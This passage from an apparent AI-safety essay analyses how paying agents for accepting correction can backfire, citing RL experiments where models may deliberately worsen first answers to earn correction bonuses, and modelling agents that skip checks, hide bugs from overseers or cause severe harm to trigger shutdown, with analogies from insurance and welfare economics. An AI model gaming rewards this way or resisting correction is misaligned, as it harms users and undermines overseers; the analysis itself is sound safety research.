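Here the large reward for accepting updates did teach agents to accept them, so they could also have learned to seek them. Hudson writes in the main text that an agent trained with this reward, when next to only a ripe fruit, will often ignore it to "pursue supervised fruits so that it can get updated". In the appendix, however, Hudson writes that the best strategy for such an agent "is not demonstrated". That strategy is to ignore ripe fruit, head straight for a supervised one and get updated as soon as possible.

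Both statements can be true. For the first, Hudson compared each group's choices with those of agents trained on the same task without any updates. The agents with the large payment differed much more from these agents when they were next to a ripe fruit than when they were not, so the payment had changed which fruit they took. Hudson interprets this as skipping the ripe fruit in order to get updated, which is reasonable because the payment was the only thing that made supervised fruit more valuable than any other.

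The evidence for the second statement is how long agents took to be updated. Agents that sought out supervised fruit efficiently should get updated sooner than agents trained with Hudson's method, which have no reason to prefer it. When fruit was plentiful, the average time to an update was 2.19 steps with the large reward and 2.18 with Hudson's method. At the middle density, the agents with the large reward were slower, at 2.44 steps against 2.22. When fruit was scarce, they were faster, at 2.39 against 3.07, but they accepted no update in a quarter of their runs. The shorter time could mean that they sought out supervised fruit. However, if the only agents updated were those that happened to start beside a supervised fruit, the average would be short even if none sought it out.

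A large event reward made agents pass up harmless reward next to them, apparently in favour of the behaviour that leads to correction, but they did not form an effective plan for this. Hudson attributes the agents' lower acceptance rates on the sparser maps to how rarely they encountered the event reward.

### The progress bonus

Language models trained to revise their own answers offer a second kind of evidence. Here the correction is a change to an answer, and the qualifying failure is a wrong first answer. The model gets a second attempt whether or not its first answer is wrong, but a wrong first answer gives it something to correct, and some training schemes reward that correction.

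*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, an early and influential scheme from Google DeepMind. The model answers a problem, reads an instruction saying that its solution may contain an error, and answers again. Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Rewarding the answers in the ordinary way taught the model to write the best first answer it could and then repeat it with minor changes or none, rather than to revise it.

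SCoRe deals with this in two stages. In the first stage, training rewards only the second answer and penalises the model for letting its first answers drift from those of the original model. In the second stage, training rewards both answers and adds a progress bonus to the reward for the second:

α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and α is a positive number, "ideally larger than 1.0". The total reward is then r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), which gives the following results:

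| First answer | Second answer | No bonus | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more (1 + α) than two right answers (2). But a model that fails first may not recover. If it recovers with probability s, failing first has an expected reward of s(1 + α), which exceeds 2 when α is greater than 2/s − 1. A model that recovers nine times in ten gains from failing first once α is above about 1.2. When α is 10, a model gains even if it recovers only one time in five.

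These totals matter only if training gives the first answer credit for what happens in the second turn. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) says that SCoRe computes the reward for each turn independently. If so, a wrong first answer scores 0, and the bonus strengthens only the second answer that earned it. An agent that plans across both turns would still have an incentive to fail first, but the training would not directly teach it to do so.

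Kumar and colleagues' results show little sign that the training made first answers worse. On 500 mathematics problems, SCoRe raised the accuracy of first answers from 52.6 to 60.0 per cent, and of second answers from 41.4 to 64.4 per cent. Without the progress bonus, first answers were still 60.0 per cent accurate, but second answers were less accurate than with it, at 62.6 per cent. On a programming test of 164 problems, the accuracy of first answers fell from 53.7 to 52.4 per cent, a difference of only two problems.

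### Models that lowered their first answers

Cho and colleagues did see first answers get worse. They trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write short programs and then revise them, and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. Their reward can be written as

(r₂ − r₁) + w·r₁,

where w is a weight that sets how much a good first program counts. With w at 0 the reward is pure improvement, and they report that training often increased it "by deliberately decreasing" the first score. "Deliberately" claims more than their learning curves can show. The curves show that training favoured weaker first programs, which it could do without the model having any plan to fail.

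The value chosen for w was 0.5. This still gives a reward of 1 for a wrong program followed by a right one and only 0.5 for two right ones, yet first answers improved. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on a standard set of Python problems rose from 9.0 to 45.0 per cent on the first attempt and from 10.2 to 54.2 per cent on the second.

A probable explanation is that small models find it hard to write two different programs. In an earlier test of the same model, 93 per cent of its failed second attempts were nearly identical to the first. Anything it learned about programming would therefore tend to improve both answers. With w at 0.5, improving both by one point earns half a point, so training can easily raise the reward. With w at 0, the same improvement earns nothing, and training can raise the reward only by widening the gap between the two answers' scores. If so, a model better able to control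 its two answers separately would be more likely to exploit the weight of 0.5.

The most explicit report comes from two Microsoft researchers, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026). In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, they trained models to keep right answers under pressure and give up wrong ones. The model answers a question, argues against its own answer in a separate context, judges whether the argument's answer is right, and then gives a final answer. Training rewards the first answer, the judgment and the final answer. The researchers point out that a model rewarded for correcting a flawed first answer has an obvious way to cheat. It can make the first answer worse "so that there is always something to correct". They add that this exploit "has been observed in this codebase", but don't give a rate or the reward settings that produced it alongside the remark.

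Under the final reward scheme, a model that gets its first answer wrong on purpose breaks even at best and usually scores lower. A right first answer earns 1 point, a correct ruling 0.4 and a right final answer 1, so a model that is right throughout gets 2.4. A right final answer earns 2 points instead of 1 if both the first answer and the opposing answer were wrong. A model that fails on purpose and then gets the ruling and final answer right therefore also gets 2.4 if the opposing answer is wrong, but only 1.4 if it is right.

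Abbasloo and Cheng also checked for the exploit and found that the accuracy of first answers did not fall during training. They treat this as a safeguard and not as a finding, because training raised accuracy under every reward they tried, and a general improvement could hide some deliberate failures. A better test is a comparison with models trained only to answer correctly, which had no reason to fail first, much like the comparison with other mortgage companies in the Countrywide study. On nine public benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's first answers were 55.6 per cent accurate after training with self-criticism and 54.1 per cent after training for accuracy alone. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 36.9 and 37.0 per cent. Neither comparison suggests that the models trained with self-criticism gave wrong first answers on purpose.

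Two other checks cover different ways to cheat. The first is whether the model copies the answer in the opposing argument. Its final answer matched the opposing one 69 per cent of the time when training rewarded only the first answer, but 39 to 42 per cent of the time when training also rewarded the ruling. The second is how often answers were badly formatted, which might also have distorted the reward. That rate stayed below 2 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that a model that stubbornly refused valid challenges would pass all of these checks, so they penalise that separately.

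They also retrained both models with SCoRe, using an α of 10, which makes a wrong answer followed by a correct one worth 11, against 2 for two correct answers. The results for Qwen3-8B look harmless, with first answers 55.3 per cent accurate. The results for Gemma-2 9B are harder to interpret. Its first answers averaged 32.9 per cent accuracy, about four points below the model trained for accuracy alone, but the three training runs differed widely. On school mathematics questions it scored 66.7 per cent, against 85.2. About 5 per cent of its first answers were also unreadable, and correcting an unreadable answer earns the same progress bonus as correcting a wrong one.

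This might mean that the model had begun to exploit the bonus, but there is another possible explanation. For half of SCoRe's training, the model's first answers have to stay close to those of the original Gemma, which were only 27.0 per cent accurate, so they may have had less time to improve. Comparing runs with α at 10 and at 0 would help to show which explanation is right.

These brief reports cover small models that were revising their own answers, and nobody rewarded the models for letting a person stop or change them. A programming agent that breaks a build because it has learned that accepting the repair earns a high reward would be much stronger evidence. The cases do suggest that how often agents receive a reward matters as much as its size. In Hudson's first experiment, agents almost never collected the reward of 128 and did not learn to seek it, whereas a reward for improvement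 is available on every problem.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered a simpler version of this problem in the 1990s. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting reward each time it approached the goal and losing none as it moved away, so it could keep collecting reward without ever reaching the goal.

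Extra reward that guides an agent towards a goal is called shaping. If an agent is rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalized for riding away, it can collect more reward by repeatedly riding away and back. Rewarding each correction can create the same kind of loop. If recovering from a lapse earns a reward and the lapse carries no penalty, the agent gains reward each time it lapses and recovers.

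Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known faults of this kind to rewards that lack a particular form. In that form, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for better states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay. The agent receives a reward for reaching a better state and a penalty for falling back to a worse one.

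To see what happens over several steps, add up the discounted payments along a path from s₀ to sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Everything cancels except the two ends, which leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The total depends on where the agent starts, where it finishes and how many steps it takes, but not on its route. If the agent returns to its starting state s₀ after n steps, the total is (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀). It would get the same total by staying in s₀ for n steps, so going around the loop adds no extra reward.

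Suppose a working program has a potential of 10, a broken one has a potential of 4, and γ is 0.9. Breaking the program gives a reward of 0.9 × 4 − 10 = −6.4. Repairing it on the next step gives 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, which is discounted to 4.5, so the total is −1.9. Leaving the program alone for both steps gives the same total, because the reward for each step is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 and the second is discounted to −0.9. If each repair instead gave a fixed reward of 6 and breaking the program had no penalty, breaking and repairing it would give 5.4, while leaving it alone would give 0.

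This holds for whole plans as well as for loops, so adding such a reward never changes which plan is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. If the designer knows nothing more about the environment, any other extra reward for moving between states may make a worse plan look best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the analysis to all changes to a reward function that leave the best plans unchanged.

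### Where the starting point is up to the agent

SCoRe's progress bonus resembles the safe form, potential-based shaping, but omits the reward for the first answer. It does penalize spoiling a right answer as much as it rewards repairing a wrong one. Suppose the potential is α times the score of the latest answer, and 0 before the model has answered. With no discounting, potential-based shaping would give αr₁ for the first answer and α(r₂ − r₁) for the second, where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' scores. SCoRe gives only the second amount, so a model that starts with a wrong answer loses no bonus for doing so and collects the full bonus when it recovers.

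If the designers add the missing payment, the two amounts add up to αr₂. Two right answers then earn 2 + α in total, and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. Being right the first time therefore earns 1 more, however large α is.

But the progress bonus was meant to reward revising more than getting the answer right at once and leaving it alone. Once the missing reward is added, it can no longer do that. The experiments of Cho and colleagues show the same conflict. When they set w to 1, the reward depended only on the second answer, so failing first earned nothing extra, but the model didn't learn to correct itself. Their compromise of 0.5 taught it to revise but left some reward for failing first.

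The same problem arises whenever the recipient of a reward can influence the baseline for measuring improvement, as the chemical plants could. A programming agent rewarded for reducing the number of bugs would gain by writing a first draft full of them. Designers can prevent this by measuring from a point the agent cannot affect, such as the state of the code before it started work.

Potential-based shaping leaves the best plan unchanged, so it cannot make an agent accept shutdown if the agent's best plan was to refuse. Hudson's standard agents would still gain by refusing the official request and walking on to the goal. To change that, designers need a reward that alters which plan is best, and the guarantee against profitable loops does not cover such a reward.

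## Less care to prevent failures, and helpers who cannot refuse

Compensating an agent for correction can make failures more common even if nobody causes one on purpose. Running tests and keeping backups takes effort, and an agent that loses little by failing has little reason to do either. This problem starts at lower levels of compensation than deliberate failure does. An agent gains from causing its own correction only when the payoff gap is positive, but it has less reason to be careful as soon as compensation covers part of what it loses by being corrected.

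### What care is worth to the agent

Let e be the amount of care an agent takes, k(e) the cost of that care, and p(e) the probability that the agent fails and people correct it. V is still its value if it carries on and C its value if corrected. The agent can expect

p(e)C + (1 − p(e))V − k(e).

More care makes failure less likely, so the slope p′(e) is negative, and −p′(e) measures how fast the chance of failure falls as care increases. Avoiding a failure is worth V − C to the agent. The return on a little more care is therefore

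−p′(e)(V − C),

and the agent adds care only while this exceeds the extra cost, k′(e). Exact compensation makes V − C zero. The return is then zero however well the care would work, and the agent takes none that costs it anything.

Suppose a programming agent can run up to three checks on its code before delivering it. Each check lowers the agent's payoff by 0.6. Unchecked code fails 40 per cent of the time, and each check halves that rate. Carrying on is worth 10 to the agent, and the table gives its expected value when correction is worth 0, 5 or 10.

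| Checks | Chance of failure | C = 0 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 20% | 7.4 | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 10% | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 5% | 7.7 | 7.95 | 8.2 |

Without compensation, the agent runs two checks and fails 10% of the time. If compensation covers half its loss, it runs one check and fails 20% of the time, even though the payoff gap is still −5 and it would lose heavily by failing on purpose. With exact compensation, it runs no checks and fails 40% of the time. If each failure costs the owners 50, exact compensation raises their expected loss per delivery from 5 to 20.

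Economists analyzed the same problem for insurance in the 1970s. In *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, Shavell (1979) considers both insurers that can observe how careful a customer is and insurers that can't. The first can charge careless customers more, while the second have to leave customers with part of the loss.

Holmstrom (1979) shows in *Moral hazard and observability* that the best policy is a plain deductible if care changes only the chance of an accident, not its size, and the insurer does not mind risk. The customer pays a fixed amount after any accident and the insurer pays the rest. There is no reason to make customers pay more for bigger accidents, because the size of the damage gives no information about how careful they were.

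Even the best contract recovers only some of the lost care. In another of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run, and the employer can see when the machine breaks down but not how much effort the repairman made. With Holmstrom's numbers, the repairman puts in half the effort the employer could require if he could watch the work, so the machine runs half as long on average.

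A deductible has a drawback in insurance because customers dislike risk and have to carry some of it. An agent that simply maximises expected reward is indifferent to risk, but V − C is also what it gains by avoiding correction. At a payoff gap of −5, the programming agent would give up as much as 1 unit of reward to cut the chance of its own correction by 20 percentage points. It could do that by checking its code, or by hiding the bug from the people who would correct it. Designers who rely on V − C to keep an agent careful therefore leave it with a reason to resist correction, as Holtman found with partial compensation.

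### When the agent's own goal counts the failure as bad

An agent can have a reason to avoid failure that has nothing to do with correction. Suppose a failure destroys records that the agent's own goal values at 8, and correction does not bring them back. Call this loss D. The return on a little more care becomes

−p′(e)(V − C + D),

which under exact compensation is −p′(e)D. With D at 8, the agent can expect 6.8 if it runs no checks, 7.8 with one, 8.0 with two and 7.8 with three. It runs two, as it did when nobody compensated it.

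This holds only if the compensation does not change D, and that depends on how the designers calculate it. If people press the button after every failure, the 2015 formula gives the agent 10 even when it has destroyed the records, just as it gave 10 for tails in the coin example. The agent then has no reason to run any checks, however much it values the records. Holtman's term gives it only 2, the value of continuing once the records are gone, so the agent bears the loss and stays careful.

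How much care an agent would lose in practice depends on why it was careful. An assistant that learned to test its code because working code earned reward in training would keep testing it. But a data-cleaning agent scored only on how many records it processes would make backups only because an engineer stops it if data goes missing. If it were fully compensated for being stopped, it would have no reason to make them.

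Correction is most needed for the failures that the agent's goal ignores. If the designers forgot to account for some harm in the goal, D is zero for that harm, and the agent's only reason to prevent it may have been the wish to avoid correction.

### Layoffs that employers only partly pay for

Unemployment insurance in the United States gives some idea of how much behaviour changes when somebody else bears part of a loss. A worker who loses a job can usually collect about half of their former pay for up to six months. States fund these benefits with a tax on employers, and an employer's rate rises when its former workers claim. On average, however, employers repay only 29 per cent of the benefits that their layoffs cause, according to figures that Komatsu (2024) cites in *Temporary Layoffs and Unemployment Insurance*.

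An employer with too little work for a month can therefore send people home, let the insurance fund pay them, and call them back when orders recover. The employer did not cause the slump, but it could have kept its staff on or found them other work. These options are its equivalent of running checks, and they become less attractive when the fund pays most of the cost of a layoff.

The economist Robert Topel estimated in 1983 that this subsidy raised unemployment from temporary layoffs by 30 per cent, as Duggan, Johnston and Guo (2022) report in *Experience Rating as an Automatic Stabilizer*. Martin Feldstein had earlier attributed half of such unemployment to the subsidy. *The Effects of Unemployment Insurance Taxes and Benefits on Layoffs*, which used records of individual firms and workers, attributed over 20 per cent of temporary layoffs to the part of the cost that employers do not pay.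 Card and Levine (1994), in *Unemployment Insurance Taxes and the Cyclical and Seasonal Properties of Unemployment*, found fewer temporary layoffs where employers paid more of the cost, with the largest difference in recessions.

Komatsu compared states as they changed their benefits between 2001 and 2018. When benefits rose by 10 per cent, about 4 per cent more workers moved from a job to a temporary layoff. The increase was small, roughly one extra layoff a month for every 5,700 workers. Permanent layoffs did not change measurably, so employers seem to have temporarily laid off people they would otherwise have kept at work.

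The evidence from a sudden benefit cut in North Carolina is less clear. In July 2013 the state lowered its maximum weekly benefit from about $550 to $350, and the average benefit fell by a fifth. Komatsu found that the monthly rate of temporary layoffs then fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points relative to other states. That is a large fall compared with the national average rate of 0.42 per cent, and the estimate from all states predicts a fall of less than 0.1 points. But permanent layoffs in North Carolina fell by a similar amount, which the national data did not predict. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the state's recovery after the recession.

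Duggan and colleagues studied the same incentive by comparing industries and states where a layoff raised an employer's tax by different amounts. An employer that laid off a tenth of its staff could expect to pay $89 more per worker the next year. This charge reduced job cuts by 9 to 11 per cent, depending on the estimate, but had no clear effect in industries with the highest tax rates, such as construction. An employer already at the state's maximum rate pays nothing extra immediately for another layoff, so the care model would predict no response. Seasonal work may be a simpler explanation, since a builder who cannot pour concrete in January has little choice but to lay off workers.

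Komatsu's model suggests another reason for temporary layoffs. Unemployment benefits make laid-off workers less eager to look for other jobs, so employers run less risk of losing them. In the model, many temporary layoffs would remain even if employers repaid all the benefits.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

A helper could restore the incentive to take care by refusing to help people who had been careless. The economist James Buchanan's 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma* explains why such a refusal is hard to carry out. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* sets out the payoffs in the main version of Buchanan's game. The first number in each cell is the helper's payoff and the second is the recipient's, and 4 is the best outcome.

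| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Helper helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Helper refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The helper prefers to help whether the recipient works more (a payoff of 4 instead of 2) or less (3 instead of 1). Because the recipient can rely on that help, they work less and get 4 instead of 3. This leaves the helper with 3 instead of 4.

The helper could threaten to refuse anyone who works less. A recipient who believed the threat would work, since working would bring 3 and not working would bring 1. But the helper would have to carry out the threat after the recipient had already stopped working, when the helper gets 3 for helping and 1 for refusing. A recipient who understands this ignores the threat.

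Refusing to help would hurt the helper as well as the recipient. The online magazine ProMarket points out that Buchanan was concerned about lasting harm to helpers as well as to recipients, whose loss of self-reliance is what critics of welfare usually worry about. To escape exploitation, a helper needs what Buchanan called strategic courage, the willingness to accept a bad outcome now to change what recipients expect later. *Altruism and Strategic Courage* adds altruism to Buchanan's model explicitly and finds that more altruistic helpers are less likely to show this courage, which makes them easier to exploit.

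Buchanan recommended taking the decision away from helpers. A helper can publish rules in advance, or hand the decision to someone whose job is to apply them. This can work, but the helper still has to resist changing the rules or dismissing the delegate when a hard case appears.

Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's own effort. In one invented example, a farm family working four hours a day cuts back to two when it receives more food than it needs. With a tractor, training and enough land to use them, the same family works eight hours, because the help makes each hour more productive. Data from Philippine households partly fit this argument. Gifts and remittances were associated with shorter working hours overall, but with longer hours among those who already worked hardest.

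The distinction also applies to correction. An engineer who repairs an agent's tools makes the agent's later work more valuable, so the agent benefits from having the rest of its work in good order. If the engineer finishes the task instead, the agent could have done less of it.

### Flood insurance and farm debts

We would expect people who count on help after a disaster to prepare less for the next one. The US federal government gives households grants and cheap loans after floods, and households can also buy flood insurance. Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, studied this aid and insurance from 2000 to 2011. Grants reduced the average cover households bought the following year by $4,000 to $5,000. This was more than the average grant of $2,984, but only about 3 per cent of average cover.

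The share of households with insurance did not fall. Kousky and colleagues think this is because the government requires people who take disaster aid to buy a policy, and they don't know what would happen without that rule. Loans had no consistent effect on insurance. This fits the theory, because a household that must repay a loan still bears most of its loss.

Other studies disagree about how aid affects the number of people with insurance. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) examined a different federal programme, which pays for clean-up and damaged infrastructure, and found that larger grants reduced the share of households with flood insurance. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found that the number of policies rose by 5.2 per cent the year after federal payouts. A flood both brings aid to a county and reminds residents of the risk, so the two effects are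 easy to confuse. Kousky and colleagues and Davlasheridze and Miao tried to separate them with instrumental variables, a method that uses only changes in aid unrelated to the demand for insurance. Their results therefore deserve more weight on this question, but the effect Kousky and colleagues measured is small.

Buying less insurance is also different from doing less to prevent damage. A family without a policy may still raise its house above the flood line, and may even have more reason to. According to the Cato Institute's *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma*, the economists Paul Raschky and Manijeh Schwindt studied 5,089 natural disasters in 81 developing countries and found that past foreign aid made countries less inclined to take protective measures. The institute campaigns for smaller government and cites the study in arguing against public disaster relief.

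India's 2008 farm debt waiver shows how debt relief can change what people expect in the future. The government cancelled overdue loans in full for farmers with up to two hectares of land, and in part for larger farmers who repaid the rest. Only loans already overdue at the end of 2007, before the announcement, were covered, so farmers could not qualify by defaulting in response. *The Economic Effects of a Borrower Bailout* (Giné and Kanz, 2018) nevertheless found that repayment later worsened faster in districts where the waiver had cancelled more debt. The study found no sign that banks there had begun taking more risk.

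Farming may have been in worse trouble in those districts, but that would not explain why defaults followed the electoral calendar more closely after the waiver. Borrowers apparently expected politicians to cancel debts again when they needed votes. The early cut-off date had kept borrowers from qualifying for the first waiver by defaulting, but it gave them no reason to think the government would refuse a second one.

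### Overseers who have to step in

An overseer who reliably catches mistakes can make even a well-meaning agent less careful. The programming agent described earlier receives exact compensation, but its goal counts each failure as a loss of 8. Without review, it runs two checks on its work, and 10 per cent of the work fails. If reviewers catch three-quarters of failures before they do any damage, the average loss from a failure falls to 2. A first check then prevents an expected loss of only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 the agent gives up to run it. The agent therefore stops checking, and 40 per cent of its work fails. Reviewers catch three-quarters of those failures, so 10 per cent of the agent's work still reaches users with a failure, the same share as without review.

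The reviewers could threaten to let bugs through unless the agent checks its own code. But carrying this out would hurt their own users, so the threat has the same weakness as the one Buchanan describes.

The problem is worse if the agent gains from shutdown. Buchanan's second version of the game, which he called passive, fits this case. In it, the helper prefers not to help a person who is managing, but steps in when that person stops managing. The table applies this version to an overseer and an agent with a positive payoff gap, with the overseer's number first.

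| | Agent works properly | Agent does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer leaves it running | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Overseer shuts it down | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |

If the agent works properly, the overseer leaves it running and the agent gets 2. If it does harm, the overseer shuts it down, because doing so gives the overseer 2 instead of 1, and the agent gets 4. An agent that can predict this will do harm to get the higher payoff.

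The overseer could prevent this by committing in advance to leave the agent running whatever it did. The agent would then prefer working properly, at 2, to doing harm, at 1. But nobody should make that commitment about a dangerous machine, because some harm will come from accidents or unforeseen faults, and the overseer would have to let that continue too. A relief agency can decide to accept a few wrongly refused claims in order to keep a strict rule, but an overseer who refuses to press the button gives up the protection it was meant to provide.

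The agent also gains most from causing serious harm. Suppose its payoff gap is +5 and any act of damage reduces its payoff by 0.5. A minor bug leads the overseer to shut it down 20 per cent of the time, so causing one gains the agent 0.2 × 5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Wiping a customer's database leads to shutdown 95 per cent of the time, so it gains the agent 4.25. People sensibly overlook small faults and react to large ones, but this makes the most harmful act the surest way to get a correction.

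Relief programmes also respond most reliably to the worst cases, but their recipients have to live through the hardship themselves, as families in New York's shelters did. When an AI system wipes a customer's database, the customer bears the loss. Unless the system's own goal counts that loss, the damage can grow without making the outcome any worse for the system.

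## Eligibility rules that discourage deliberate failure

An agent gains from causing its own correction when Δp(C − V) > c, and a programme's rule-makers can change every quantity in that inequality. If they pay only for events that recipients cannot influence, Δp is zero. If they turn away anyone who failed on purpose, C falls only for those people. They can also make every recipient bear part of the loss, or limit how often anyone can claim. All these rules exclude some people who need help, and some are much less effective for a machine than for a homeowner.

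### A date that has already passed

On 14 April 2016, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that the two companies would cancel part of the debt of some homeowners who owed more than their homes were worth (FHFA, 2016). Borrowers could qualify only if they had been at least 90 days behind on their payments on 1 March, six weeks before the announcement, so nobody could become eligible by deliberately falling behind after hearing about it.

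Under the programme, servicers would cut a loan to 115 per cent of the home's value, as long as this cancelled no more than 30 per cent of the balance. Someone who owed $250,000, including arrears, on a home worth $200,000 would have $20,000 written off. At the start of that year, about 720,000 borrowers owed more than their homes were worth but were up to date or less than 90 days behind on their payments. The companies expected only about 33,000 borrowers to be eligible. Under an open-ended rule, the people who might have stopped paying to qualify would have far outnumbered those the programme was meant to help.

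FHFA chose the past date partly to show that this was a last offer left over from the financial crisis, and partly to avoid encouraging strategic default. The agency's reasoning is convincing even without an estimate of how many defaults the date prevented. The Countrywide settlement, which let borrowers qualify after the announcement, shows that the lack of such a date can encourage strategic default.

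A borrower who lost a job in January 2016 and first missed a payment in February was too late to qualify, even if the hardship was real. The companies' ordinary modification limited the loss, because it already deferred the same $20,000 without interest until the end of the loan. The monthly payment would be the same, but the borrower would still owe the money. FHFA also excluded people who had begun a trial modification with a first payment due before May, so seeking help early disqualified some borrowers.

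An eligibility cutoff set in the past works best the first time it is used. India's farm debt waiver also had such a cutoff, but farmers apparently came to expect another waiver. An AI developer who compensated a system for corrections made before some past date would face the same difficulty at the next round of training. Although the system could not change its record, it could learn that corrections tend to be compensated afterwards.

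### Money that doesn't follow the label

A state that supports disabled pupils every year can't keep using past dates, but it can stop paying by the number of pupils classified as disabled. Several US states and the federal government distribute special education money mainly by total enrolment, at a fixed amount per pupil. Dhuey and Lipscomb (2013) call this method census funding in *Funding Special Education by Total District Enrollment*. If a state pays $600 for every pupil, a district of 1,000 pupils gets $600,000 whether it classifies 80 of them as disabled or 160.

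Dhuey and Lipscomb (2011) found that disability rates fell where states moved to funding per head. Rates fell immediately in the milder categories and gradually in the severe ones. Among high school pupils, the fall came partly from more of them leaving special education. Together with the Texas evidence, this makes a good case that how states fund special education affects how many children schools classify as disabled.

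The quick fall in the milder categories doesn't settle whether the schools had been classifying too many children before or too few afterwards, because milder disabilities are easy both to invent and to overlook. Dhuey and Lipscomb also found that districts sent more pupils with severe disabilities to outside schools, which they consider consistent with a response to incentives. They found weaker evidence that requests for dispute resolution increased, as one would expect if some parents thought their children were going without help.

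Districts that really do have more disabled children lose out, since they get no more money than their neighbours. According to a summary by the research centre PACE, Dhuey and Lipscomb suggest adjusting the payments for local wages, population density, poverty and exceptionally expensive disabilities. These adjustments are sensible because a district has little control over any of these factors. A cruder rule caps the number of pupils a state will pay for. AIR's *Understanding State Funding Models for Special Education* (2026) reports no evidence that caps help schools identify the right children, and some evidence that they penalise districts where disability is more common.

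### Insurance that pays for dry weather

Ordinary crop insurance pays a farmer whose harvest fails, so an insured farmer has less reason to weed or irrigate. A deductible reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Rainfall insurance instead pays when a weather station records too little rain during the growing season. The farmer can't influence the reading, and the payment is the same whether the crop lives or dies. A farmer who saves half the crop in a drought gets the full payment and keeps the surviving crop, so the insurance doesn't weaken the incentive to take care.

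The drawback is that the station's record may not match what happens in the field, a problem insurers call basis risk. Suppose a farm's crop fails in 20 years out of 100 and the station records a drought in 20, but the two coincide only 14 times. The farmer is paid in six years with good harvests and gets nothing for six of the 20 failed crops, including every failure from pests or flooding. A family that has spent its savings on premiums may be worse off in one of those uncompensated years than if it had never bought the policy.

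### Correcting an AI on a schedule or at random

The AI counterpart is a correction that doesn't depend on the agent's behavior. Operators might shut an agent down for inspection every Friday, or decide by lot each morning whether to do so. Failing then doesn't change the probability of correction (Δp = 0), so the agent gains nothing from it, however large the payoff gap is. The designers could therefore reward the agent generously for submitting, without having to match the reward to the value of its unfinished work.

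Choosing the stopping day by lot is better than fixing it in advance, because an agent that knows it will stop on Friday can finish a risky job on Thursday or leave a mess that will appear only after the inspection. With either method, Δp is zero only if the agent can't influence the calendar or the lottery. If the payoff gap is positive, the agent has a reason to try to influence them, and a larger payment strengthens that reason.

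People want to be able to correct a machine because it may go wrong, but stopping it at random doesn't respond to faults. If operators have a 5 per cent chance of stopping an agent each day, a fault that appears today will last 20 days on average. A vigilant overseer, in the sense of *Human Control*, must request shutdown whenever it is called for, but may also request it at other times. Operators can therefore add random stops, but they must still stop the agent in response to harm. An overseer who knows more about what the agent will do can stay vigilant with fewer requests.

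Operators could combine random corrections with corrections that follow a fault, and reward the agent only for accepting the random ones. The agent would then gain nothing by breaking things, but it would lose by being caught with a fault, so it would have a reason to hide faults and avoid the people looking for them. Scheduled correction is useful for maintenance and routine inspection, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of getting an agent to accept correction after a fault.

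### Asking why the failure happened

Many programmes still require a failure but exclude anyone who caused it deliberately. In the United States, for example, a worker who quits without good cause normally can't collect unemployment insurance. This rule discourages people from quitting to get a paid break, but it means somebody has to establish why each job ended. The two witnesses have opposing interests, because the worker wants the benefit and the employer's tax may rise if the claim succeeds. A worker whose manager made the job unbearable may have a good reason for leaving but be unable to prove it.

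In one aviation scheme, the recipient reports the failure and an agency then has to judge it. In December 1974 a Trans World Airlines flight crashed in the mountains of Virginia, killing 92 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots and controllers to report mistakes and near misses before they led to crashes, but it was also the agency that punished them. Its first reporting programme, in 1975, attracted little support. The following year NASA began collecting the reports instead and removing the names (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). If anyone filed a report within five days of an incident, the FAA generally waived disciplinary action against everyone involved.

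More than 5,000 reports came in each year, compared with the 2,000 the designers had expected, and most concerned human error. The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, nevertheless tried to end the waiver in 1979. He complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. According to the FAA, the waiver had blocked 116 actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324.

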